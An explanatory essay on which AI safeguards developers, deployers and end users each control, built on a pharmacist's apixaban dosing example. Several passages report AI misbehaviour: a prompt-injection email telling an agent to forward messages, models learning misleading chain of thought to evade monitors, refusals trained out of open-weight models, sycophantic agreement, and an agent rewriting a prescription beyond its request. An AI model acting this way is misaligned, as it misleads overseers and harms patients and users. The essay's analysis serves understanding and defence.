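# Safeguards that only the end user of an AI model can apply

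## What developers, deployers and users each control

An AI safeguard is a measure that prevents or limits the harm an AI system does. The companies that build the systems apply the best-known safeguards. They select the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen inputs and outputs, and look for misuse after release. Other safeguards depend on the user, who decides which documents to give the model, which accounts to connect to it, whether to check its answer and whether to act on it. An *upstream safeguard* is in place before the model reaches the user. A *user-only safeguard* fails unless the user performs it, whatever anyone has done upstream.

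The systems discussed here are general-purpose ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which handle many kinds of task from a written request. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys how such systems work and fail. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees of over 30 countries. It covers evidence up to December 2025, and its account of how developers build and guard models has held up better than its findings on what models can do, which have dated quickly.

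### A question about a dose

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an AI assistant what dose of apixaban a patient should take. Apixaban (Eliquis) prevents blood clots but raises the risk of bleeding. The patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Under the drug's American label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* of April 2025, most such patients take 5 mg twice a day. The dose drops to 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: they are 80 or older, they weigh 60 kg or less, or their serum creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) is 1.5 mg/dL or more.

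The patient is 83, and her creatinine is 1.1. Last year's record gives her weight as 64 kg, so she meets only one condition for a lower dose, her age, and the rule gives 5 mg. But she weighed 58 kg on the ward this morning, so she now meets two conditions and the rule gives 2.5 mg. An assistant that applies the rule correctly to the old weight will still get the wrong dose. Her other medicines matter too. If she takes the antifungal ketoconazole, the label's instructions are to halve a 5 mg dose, and to avoid the combination in someone already on 2.5 mg. The rule applies only to atrial fibrillation. Treatment for a new clot in a leg vein starts with 10 mg twice a day for a week.

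The developer shapes the answer long before anyone asks the question. Its staff collect and clean a vast body of text, then run *pre-training*, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months while software adjusts its numerical weights. In *post-training*, people or automatic checks score the model's outputs, and further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. By the end, the model can probably reproduce the apixaban rule, since developers collect text such as drug labels and textbooks, but it has no information about what this patient weighs this morning.

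Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. For the pharmacist's assistant, a medical software company might rent access to a developer's model and build the rest of the system around it. The company writes the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before the pharmacist's message. It may also link the assistant to a drug database, and it decides whether the assistant can open patient records.

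*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training to shape the behaviour of its Claude models, calls a company that deploys a model an operator. Under this document, the operator can change the model's defaults within bounds that Anthropic sets, and the user can adjust them further within bounds that the operator allows. It also notes that operators often do not follow conversations as they happen.

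The hospital decides whether to buy the assistant, which staff may use it and for what, and which hospital records to connect to it.

The pharmacist controls the rest. She types the patient's weight as 64 or 58, or leaves it out and lets the assistant fetch it from the record. She may also forget to mention the ketoconazole. Her words are combined with the system prompt, the conversation so far, any files, stored memory and the results of tools to form the *context*, which is everything the model reads before answering. The model has no other information about the case and cannot verify that she is a pharmacist. Askell and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a user claims to be a nurse and asks about overdoses. They conclude that the model should answer, with care, unless something in the context makes the claim implausible. Once the assistant returns a dose, the pharmacist can compare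 it with the label before she approves a prescription and a nurse hands over the tablets.

### The three roles

The *developer* is the organisation that trains a model or supplies an AI system. In the example, both the company that trained the model and the software company that built the assistant are developers. The *deployer* is an organisation or professional that uses the system in its work, here the hospital. The *end user* is the person who gives the model its task and decides whether to act on its output. The patient who takes the tablet has none of these roles.

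Developers and deployers have legal counterparts in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Both terms remain in the consolidated text of July 2026, which is reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The Act also uses "operator" as an umbrella term for providers, deployers, importers and others, which differs from Anthropic's use of the word.

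The patient's daughter who puts the same question to a chatbot is an end user and not a deployer, because of the exception for personal use. One person can also hold two roles. A pharmacist who owns her shop and chooses her own software is both deployer and end user. A programmer who builds an app on someone else's model and then uses it is both operator and user in Anthropic's terms. Organisations can also change roles. The law firm Freshfields notes that under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer can count as the provider of a high-risk system in certain conditions.

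### What upstream safeguards can observe

Training is the earliest safeguard. Developers remove some harmful material from the data so that the model never learns from it. They use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate the model's outputs and training pushes it towards the kind they rate well. They also construct attacks on the model and train it to handle them properly, which is called adversarial training. At this stage developers can observe only their own examples, ratings and test results, so they have to hope that what the model learned carries over to the requests that will come after release.

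The ratings also have a weakness, because raters who cannot tell a right answer from a plausible one will reward plausibility. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether warfarin, an older anticoagulant, would suit a 75-year-old woman with high blood pressure, atrial fibrillation, chronic kidney disease and a history of falls. The model weighs the risk of stroke against the risk of internal bleeding. Judging this answer takes medical training, and even an experienced doctor would need time. In one experiment that the report describes, human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct without making the answers correct more often.

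Filters are programs that run while a model is in use. They examine a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user, and block what looks harmful, such as instructions for a weapon. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks get past them and they require extra computing power. A filter can examine only the text, so one that screens for dangerous content would let through both "5 mg twice daily" and "2.5 mg twice daily", even if one of them is the wrong dose for the patient.

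Developers and deployers can also monitor how a model is used. They can log conversations, search them for signs of malicious use and close the accounts responsible. They can inspect the model's *chain of thought*, the intermediate text that many models generate before an answer, or check activity inside the model for signs of deception. These methods can catch things that the final answer conceals, but none is fully reliable. For instance, a model trained to produce a harmless-looking chain of thought can learn to produce a misleading one. A monitor in the pharmacy assistant would have access to the weight that someone entered, but not to the ward scales unless someone had connected them.

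*Product defaults* are a system's initial settings. They determine which tools are on, which actions need a person's approval, and whether the software runs in a "sandbox", a closed environment that prevents it from altering anything outside. Designers choose these settings with a typical user and a typical task in mind. A default that makes the assistant ask for a patient's weight would help a pharmacist a good deal, but the assistant would still accept a wrong weight.

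Because each safeguard can fail, developers combine several, a strategy called defence-in-depth that helps up to a point. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) said in a November 2025 update that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. That figure has little bearing on an honest user with an ordinary question, for whom other failures matter more.

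### Four failures that can get through

Models sometimes "hallucinate", producing false or invented information in the same fluent tone as correct information. The pharmacist's assistant might wrongly give the weight limit as 65 kg, or cite a guideline that does not exist. In one documented case, a model invented a discount fare for bereaved passengers. Developers can reduce these errors by training for accuracy or by having the model retrieve passages from a trusted database before it answers. Many such errors had become less common by the end of 2025. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, and they conclude that no combination of methods was yet reliable enough for critical fields. Newer models may do better than those in the study.

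**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It comes partly from the human feedback described above, because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that praises the haunting atmosphere of a user's haiku but doesn't mention that the last line has six syllables instead of the required five. A pharmacist who writes "5 mg is right for her, isn't it?" invites the same uncritical agreement, and a wrong dose could harm the patient.

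In a **prompt injection** attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, document or email that a model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an assistant that searches an inbox and finds an email telling it to forward the last ten messages to a stranger; a vulnerable model might comply. Defence is difficult because the attacker, not the user or developer, controls the hostile text. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text, blocks attacks that it detects in live traffic and has outsiders test these defences, but it says that even together these measures "are not a guarantee". In the hospital, the hostile text could be in a supplier's leaflet that the pharmacist uploads in good faith.

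**Agent actions that the user did not intend** can happen without an attacker. An *agent* is a model that plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human direction. It acts, observes the result and adjusts until the task is done or it stops to ask. Anthropic divides an agent into the model, a "harness" of instructions and limits, the tools it can use, and the environment in which it runs, and notes that a weakness in any of the last three can undo good training. Suppose the pharmacist wants a recommendation and tells an agent to "sort out her apixaban". The agent changes the prescription, cancels the old one and writes to the family doctor. Each step is a reasonable reading of the request. When an assistant only produces text, a mistake has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas an agent's mistake may already have taken effect by the time anyone reads about it. Anthropic says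 that teaching agents to recognise which questions only the user can settle is among the harder unsolved problems in building them.

### Automation bias

Another weakness, on the user's side, is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent scrutiny. Researchers documented it in aviation and monitoring tasks with conventional automated systems before finding it in work with AI, including medical diagnosis.

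Relying too heavily on an AI assistant produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, the assistant recommends a 5 mg dose that is wrong for a 58 kg patient, and the pharmacist approves it even though the chart on the desk shows the patient's weight. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an assistant that normally warns about drug interactions displays no warning because the patient's ketoconazole is missing from the record. The pharmacist assumes there is no interaction and does not ask the patient what else she takes. Errors of omission are perhaps harder to notice in oneself, because there is no statement on the screen to doubt.

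Bengio and colleagues attribute the bias partly to people overlooking signs that something is wrong, and partly to a belief that the system's judgment is better than their own. A general preference for mental shortcuts also contributes, and the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for the outcome. When a mistake could do serious harm, designers commonly keep a "human in the loop", such as the pharmacist in the hospital, who reviews the system's proposal and can overrule it, but the bias weakens this safeguard.

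## How to tell whether a safeguard can be applied only by the user

The pharmacist reviews the assistant's dose because the hospital gave her that job, but someone or something else could do much of it. A ward scale could send the patient's weight straight to the record, and a second pharmacist could compare the dose with the label. To tell whether a safeguard depends on the user, it helps to ask why it would. There seem to be four possible reasons. The safeguard may need facts that only the user has. It may consist of the user's own belief, choice or restraint. It may need independence from the system being checked. Or it may need authority that the user cannot transfer.

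This is an analytical test, not an industry standard, and the four reasons differ considerably in strength. Readers can assess each one by asking what would have to change before a developer, an employer or a machine could apply the safeguard instead. The test identifies who can apply a safeguard but doesn't predict whether that person will do it well.

### Testing the four reasons

A user's private facts matter less as models gain ways to obtain them. The assistant can ask the pharmacist for today's weight or read it from a connected record. Anthropic places Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. Those figures suggest that a model can take over some of the work of noticing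 gaps, but they don't measure whether Claude asked the right questions.

A model asks for information only when it detects that something is missing. If a patient's record gives a weight of 64 kg from last year, an assistant is unlikely to check whether it is still correct. A product could prevent this problem by requiring a weight from the past day. Other facts never reach a record, such as tablets that the patient brought home from a holiday and mentioned only to the pharmacist. It is even harder to establish what the user wants, because she may not have decided yet.

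Only the user can decide what to believe, what to do and what to refrain from doing. A colleague can warn the pharmacist and the hospital's software can block her order, but neither can decide for her whether to doubt the assistant. The screen's design can make that judgment easier or harder. If it shows the patient's weight and the date it was recorded beside the dose, she has information to question, which she wouldn't have with only an "approve" button.

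An organisation can often achieve what a user's good judgment would, even when that judgment fails. If a second pharmacist in the hospital catches the error, the patient is safe whatever the first one believed. But this requires other people, and the patient's daughter has nobody to check the answer when she is alone with a chatbot at night.

The need for an independent check is only weak evidence that the user must apply it. Asking a model whether it is sure is a poor check, because the second answer comes from the same weights and usually the same context as the first. This rules out the system as its own checker, but the check could still come from a colleague, the printed label, a dose calculator or, for a mathematical argument, a proof checker (a program that verifies each logical step). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as work that an organisation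 can divide among several people. In its hospital example, radiologists use an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the tool's performance.

A machine can also provide an independent check. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026 covers equipment that could injure someone while acting on Claude's output without human approval. The equipment or a separate controller must enforce any limits on speed, force or dose, whatever the model's output. An independent check can still use a wrong input. If the pharmacist enters the wrong weight of 64 kg into a dose calculator, it will confirm the 5 mg dose, so somebody still has to check the weight on the scales.

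The authority to apply a safeguard comes from rules, which can change. If only a pharmacist can legally approve a prescription, an assistant's approval has no legal effect, however accurate it is. But a legislature could let software renew repeat prescriptions, and the safeguard would then no longer depend on the pharmacist, even though neither she nor the model had changed. Contracts already require human review for some decisions and not others, for reasons that have little to do with ability. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to review a recommendation to refuse an insurance claim, but it allows an insurer to pay a claim on Claude's recommendation without review where the law permits.

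Formal authority alone also achieves little. Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to step in and enough control to do it. Badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

### Eleven safeguards compared

The results below come from applying the test to some common safeguards in a hosted product, where the developer or another company runs the model on its own computers. Withholding assent means not treating an answer as true until there is good reason to.

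| Safeguard | Why it might depend on the user | Who or what else can apply it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | None of the four reasons | The developer, through training and filters | Upstream |
| Looking for misuse across many accounts | None of the four reasons | The company that hosts the model | Upstream |
| Running an agent in a sandbox | None of the four reasons | The developer or deployer | Upstream |
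| Blocking prompt injection | Facts, if only the user knows where a file came from | The developer, in part | Mostly upstream |
| Choosing inputs | Facts | A model that asks, or a connected record | Shared |
| Stating the goal | Choice | Nobody, though a model can ask for it | User-only |
| Limiting an agent's tools and permissions | Choice, and authority over the accounts | The deployer, who can set a ceiling | Shared |
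| Verifying an output | Independence | A colleague, a reference work or a proof checker | Shared |
| Approving a high-stakes action | Authority | Another authorised person | Depends on the rules |
| Withholding assent | Choice | Nobody | User-only |
| Not consulting the model at all | Choice | An employer, who can block the tool at work | User-only outside work |

Choosing inputs and verifying outputs are shared safeguards, even though in practice the user usually does both because nobody else has taken them on. A hospital with enough money and a good reason could take over much of both by connecting its scales and hiring a second checker. However much it spent, it could not decide for the pharmacist what she wants to find out or whether she believes the reply.

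### How the setting changes the answer

In consumer chat, the daughter has only the developer's safeguards and her own. There is no deployer to arrange a second reader, so she alone must apply the safeguards that an employer might have helped with. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, advises its users to keep a human in the loop for important work. At home that human is usually the person who asked the question, and the daughter may know less about apixaban than the model does. Her best check is probably to phone a pharmacist.

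A workplace has more ways to divide responsibility for safeguards. The hospital can choose the product, connect current records, restrict what staff upload and require a second signature for risky drugs. OpenAI tells people who use ChatGPT at work that their company's rules come first. Involving more people also creates a risk that the pharmacist will assume the software firm tested the dosing function while the firm assumes she will check every dose.

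An agent may act before the pharmacist reads anything, so it can be too late for her to refuse. She has to decide in advance what the agent may do alone and what needs her approval. She also has more to check afterwards, because the agent's final message can be correct even if it took a wrong action earlier.

The largest shift comes with *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with a suitable computer can download and run them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model that it hosts: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy and, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, cannot take the model back. It can try to build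 in watermarks or fingerprints that help to trace altered copies, and it can study abuse of comparable hosted systems. The developer can learn something about misuse in general from these methods, but they don't help a user at home whose model has just given him the wrong dose.

Refusals come with the download, because training put them in the weights, but a person with some skill can train them away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Many users lack the skill or the incentive, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the worry is mainly about determined attackers. Still, refusing dangerous requests is an upstream safeguard in a hosted product, whereas in a downloaded model it depends partly on the restraint of whoever runs it. The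 home user also becomes responsible for sandboxing, and has to build a sandbox or pick software that includes one. He may also keep running an old version long after the developer has corrected its faults.

A user who runs a model at home can keep a patient's records on his own computer, so he has less reason to leave relevant facts out of the input for privacy.

### How companies divide the work

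Anthropic divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, each of which is a place where someone can exercise oversight. In its example, Claude files the receipts from a business trip. The model reads the receipts and works out what to do when a hotel charge exceeds the nightly limit. The harness might include an instruction to flag anything over a hundred dollars. The tools let the model submit the claim, and the environment, perhaps a company laptop or a personal phone, affects which files it can reach.

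Of these components, the developer controls the model and shares control of the harness with whoever builds the product. Users can switch tools on and off, and they or their employers choose the environment. Anthropic says that security depends on "choices made by every party involved", but it doesn't assign each component to one party. The four components also cover only the machine and its surroundings, so they leave out whether the traveller reads the finished claim and believes it.

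The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS Open, assigns responsibility much more strictly. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which CoSAI's governing board approved in May, splits an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. It calls for "exactly one accountable party per activity", so that companies cannot blame one another when something goes wrong. If a prompt injection makes a customer-service chatbot leak personal data, the model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility, the cloud platform for keeping its customers' systems separate, and the application developer for guardrails and access controls. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for deciding which data it could reach. The framework assigns none of this responsibility to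 the person using the chatbot.

The framework defines eight roles and gives the user only three short duties: follow the use policies, report problems, and follow guidance on limiting the data they enter. These duties don't include checking an answer before acting on it. That omission is understandable in a security framework, since users rely on others for most security controls, but it leaves out the safeguards that matter most to the pharmacist.

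A table in CoSAI's framework comes closer to the pharmacist's case, because it assigns accountability for each kind of text a model receives. The customer is accountable for user input in every arrangement, from rented computers to a finished product, while the application developer is accountable for documents that a finished product retrieves. So if the pharmacist types 64 kg, the customer is accountable for the error, but if the assistant fetches the same figure from the record, the software company seems to be accountable. This is odd, because the hospital's old record is at fault both times, and elsewhere the framework makes customers responsible for governing their own data. The table also puts end users and their organisations in a single column, so it doesn't separate the pharmacist's accountability from the hospital's.

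The framework assigns accountability according to how independent an agent is, on a scale from L0 to L5. At L0 and L1, where a person starts every action, the end user or organisation is primarily accountable. At L2 and L3, where a person approves plans or supervises, accountability for the agent's behaviour shifts to the application developer, who has to build approval steps and limits that work. At L4 and L5, the agent platform's provider shares that accountability with the application developer, while the organisation remains accountable for the boundaries. This sharing is hard to reconcile with the rule that exactly one party is accountable. The party accountable for a safeguard may also not be the one able to perform it. At L2, for example, the developer may be accountable for the approval screen, but only the person looking at it can decide to reject the plan.

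CoSAI leaves penalties to law and contracts. In one of its examples, a Canadian tribunal made an airline pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted the company's bereavement policy.

Developers' terms of use require more of users than CoSAI does. Anthropic applies its policy to everyone who submits inputs, including people using the app and businesses building on the model. In eleven areas, including medicine, law, credit and employment, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's recommendations about individuals before anyone relies on them. The reviewer must have any licence the law requires, the training or experience to evaluate the recommendation, and the authority to change it. The reviewer remains responsible for the result, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved.

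OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid people to automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. They also forbid tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Google's narrower *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires human supervision in high-risk domains for automated decisions that materially harm someone's rights.

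Anthropic's policy covers drug doses but exempts work in which the model applies a fixed rule or formula and makes no judgment about the individual. The apixaban rule is such a formula, so a request to apply it to three numbers might be exempt. A request to recommend a dose would not be, even if the model answered both with the same sentence.

It is easier to demand a meaningful review in terms of use than to enforce one. Anthropic monitors use and can suspend an account, and OpenAI can withdraw access. But even a developer that can read the request and the answer cannot observe whether the pharmacist considered the dose for ten minutes or two seconds. The terms may give a careful employer a reason to make time for a review, but the reviewer still has to do the thinking.

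### Is safety a property of the model?

These divisions of work are relevant to an older dispute about how much a developer can achieve by improving the model alone. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, one cannot sensibly ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The text is an ordinary email, and the harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives, so a model that reliably avoided writing phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails. Likewise, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards.

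They concluded that defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, should operate mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. They also saw an advantage in monitoring by the company that hosts a model, because an analyst can review hundreds of past requests from one account, whereas the model has to judge each request as it comes.

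Narayanan and Kapoor's argument resembles the point about facts that only the user has, since in both cases the model lacks information it needs. But the phisher withholds the information on purpose and will lie even if the model asks good questions, whereas the pharmacist wants the right answer and is happy to check the scales. Safeguards that depend on the user can protect honest people from mistakes, but they are useless when the user is the attacker. Email providers, banks and other third parties then have to provide the protection. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and it sets aside over-reliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they accepted that studying models makes sense.

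*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further, arguing that safety is a property of whole systems of people, organisations and machines, and that safety claims about one component mean little unless they specify the context in which it is used.

The best reply is that context matters but doesn't settle where the safeguards should go. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, argues that some interventions make sense in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves made an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. There is also some evidence from open-weight models, where the developer controls little except the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites findings that filtering harmful topics out of the training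 data can prevent misuse of these models more robustly, though it calls the available techniques immature overall.

The example of agents strengthens the reply, because agents can fail through the way they pursue a goal. *AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes such failures from weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight around the model. If the pharmacist asks for a recommendation and the agent rewrites the prescription, better training might have kept the agent from misreading her request, and tighter permissions might have prevented the damage. Both repairs are worth making, and neither requires her to do anything when the error occurs.

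Safety engineers have traditionally assessed a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety and contrast it with "upstream" work on a general-purpose model's tendencies, such as whether it will explain how to make a bomb. The pharmacist's assistant needs both kinds of assessment. Tests on thousands of dosing questions can measure how often a model misapplies the apixaban rule, and its developer can reduce that rate. How often the assistant works from an out-of-date weight can be measured in a trial on the ward.

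## Deciding which judgments not to hand over

A user decides what to use a model for before typing anything, and the developer takes no part in that decision. Suppose the patient is 83 and takes apixaban, a blood thinner that makes falls more dangerous. After she falls twice, her daughter opens a chatbot. The daughter could ask how much apixaban lowers the risk of stroke at her mother's age and how often it causes serious bleeding. She could ask for a letter to the doctor requesting a review. Or she could ask whether her mother should stop taking apixaban.

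When the daughter asks about strokes and bleeding, she is asking the model to find facts, and with the letter she is asking it to carry out a decision she has already made. Whether her mother should stop depends on facts and a doctor's advice, but also on what matters most to her mother, who may dread a disabling stroke far more than a bleed, or the reverse. If the daughter asks the model for a verdict, the answer will include a judgment about what matters most to her mother, whether or not the daughter notices.

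Requests often mix facts, execution and values. If the mother has told her family to keep the falls private, mentioning them in a letter also breaks her confidence. A model told only to write a clear letter will probably mention them.

### Why a more accurate model does not settle what matters

Developers can improve a model's factual accuracy by checking its answers against sources such as trial results or a drug label, and they can improve its execution by comparing the result with the instruction. They can't check a judgment about what matters in someone's life the same way, because the right judgment depends on that person's values, and developers don't have a list of them.

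*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) treats values as lasting principles that each person has to discover for herself. On this view, a model that substitutes its own values takes something from the user even if those values are good and it is trying to help her. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A model might convince him that the land is scrub when it holds endangered species. It might get the facts right but press him into the view that economic needs come first. Or he might have the facts right and keep his own values, but run short of time and submit an AI-written comment that doesn't express his position. More accurate models would help most with the first problem, the factual error about the land.

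A model's prediction of what the daughter will value is only a forecast until she endorses it, even if a model with years of her messages might predict her choice better than she could. If she hasn't made up her mind, there is nothing yet for the forecast to match.

Some decisions also concern what a person owes to others. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, leaving the decision to a machine can be an injustice even if human experts agree that the machine chose correctly. The paper's reason is that respect for the person affected requires a moral agent who takes responsibility for the decision. Improving the model's accuracy would not resolve this objection.

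### When deferring is reasonable

People are often right to follow the judgment of others. The philosopher David Enoch, whose argument appears in *Moral Deference*, holds that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. Following someone who is more likely to be right about a moral question lowers that risk, so deferring to a moral expert can be permissible, admirable or required.

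*AI as IA* (2025) applies a similar thought to machines. An investor who leaves most of his decisions to a trusted financial adviser deserves no criticism, and it should not matter whether the adviser is human or artificial. Theodore, an imagined man who takes moral advice from his phone wherever he goes and always accepts it without hesitation, is harder to defend. One possible defence is that the device has become an extension of his mind, but a company could replace it overnight, which would be odd for part of a mind.

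Sharma and colleagues also do not treat deference as a harm in itself. Children defer to parents, and some adults freely enter relationships in which another person has authority. They are concerned about deference that leads to false beliefs or to choices at odds with a person's values, especially where that person never gave informed consent.

Whether to hand over a judgment depends largely on whether the user has good reason to think the model is the better judge. An investor can look at an adviser's returns, but a person who asks whether she wronged her brother has no comparable record to consult. People also don't seem to rely heavily on the quality of the reasons they are given. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the chatbot's advice swayed people about equally with or without an argument. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not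 blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found that good reasons were no more persuasive than none, though plainly absurd ones could weaken the advice's influence.

Under Enoch's argument, then, the user still has to choose whom to follow, on which questions and for how long. A woman who thinks it over and decides to let a model settle a wedding seating plan has kept control of what she cares about. But someone who drifts into asking a model whether to leave her husband may never have decided to defer to it.

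### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues tried to measure how often people hand over such judgments, using about 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which runs the service. To protect privacy, software read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's.

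The scales measure a conversation's potential to mislead the user or displace her own judgment. The researchers also looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user saying she had acted on a false belief or regretted a message.

| Kind of distortion | What a severe case involves | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The model confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
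| Value judgment | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the model | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the model, across several parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Even the most common severe problem occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. If a large chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative figure, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily.

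The cases were most common in conversations on personal matters. Counting moderate and severe potential, the rate was about 8% for conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for those on health and on society and culture, and below 1% for those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Rates were also higher among users who treated the model as an authority, depended on it, felt attached to it or were in distress.

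Reality distortion came mostly from the model endorsing what the user already suspected, often about what another person thought or felt. The model rarely made things up outright. In the conversations about values, users asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" and the model called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". The users seldom objected. In the conversations about actions, some users collected complete scripts for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending.

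Some of these users came back unhappy. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the model had drafted or coached, and many regretted it at once. Typical phrases were "It wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result.

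These figures are an uncertain measure of harm. The scales for values and actions partly measure how much a user defers, so someone who knowingly and contentedly takes a model's advice could score as high as someone who has lost the ability to judge for themselves. The potential rates may therefore overstate harm. The rates of actual distortion are probably too low, because most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot. The researchers saw only single conversations, not what users did next, and they warn that their classifiers and summaries were imperfect. The data also cover one week of one company's product, and other models attract other users.

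In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. The models changed during that year, but the people who left ratings and what they were willing to confide may have changed too.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Records of conversations can't show what the advice caused, since nobody knows what the same people would have done without it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran experiments to test the effects of such advice. They first measured how readily 11 models take the user's side. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole,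 where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on who was at fault. In all the chosen posts, the voters had judged the writer to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a written dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who got approval felt more in the right than those who got disapproval, by about 62% and 43% in the written disputes and 25% in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those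 who had read an approving one.

The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. They also didn't sound like flattery. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model's reply called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Participants rated approving and disapproving chatbots as equally objective.

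The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. So they show that approval and disapproval lead to different outcomes, but not what the outcomes would have been without a chatbot.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people who got no AI advice, and its results are more reassuring. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest or what a company would earn. Everyone first stated which way they were leaning. Then they either decided at once or chatted for a few minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

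The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but still left people no further apart than using no chatbot did. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people somewhat more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that AI advice would push people further towards their initial leanings.

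Conlon and Schwardmann think the information in the advice outweighed the flattery. That is plausible for an investment, where a model can supply facts the user lacks. In a family quarrel, the model has only one side of the story and can add little about the other, so flattery probably counts for more. They found no difference between moral and other tasks in their experiment, but the moral choices involved strangers and small sums. Both findings may well be right for the situations tested.

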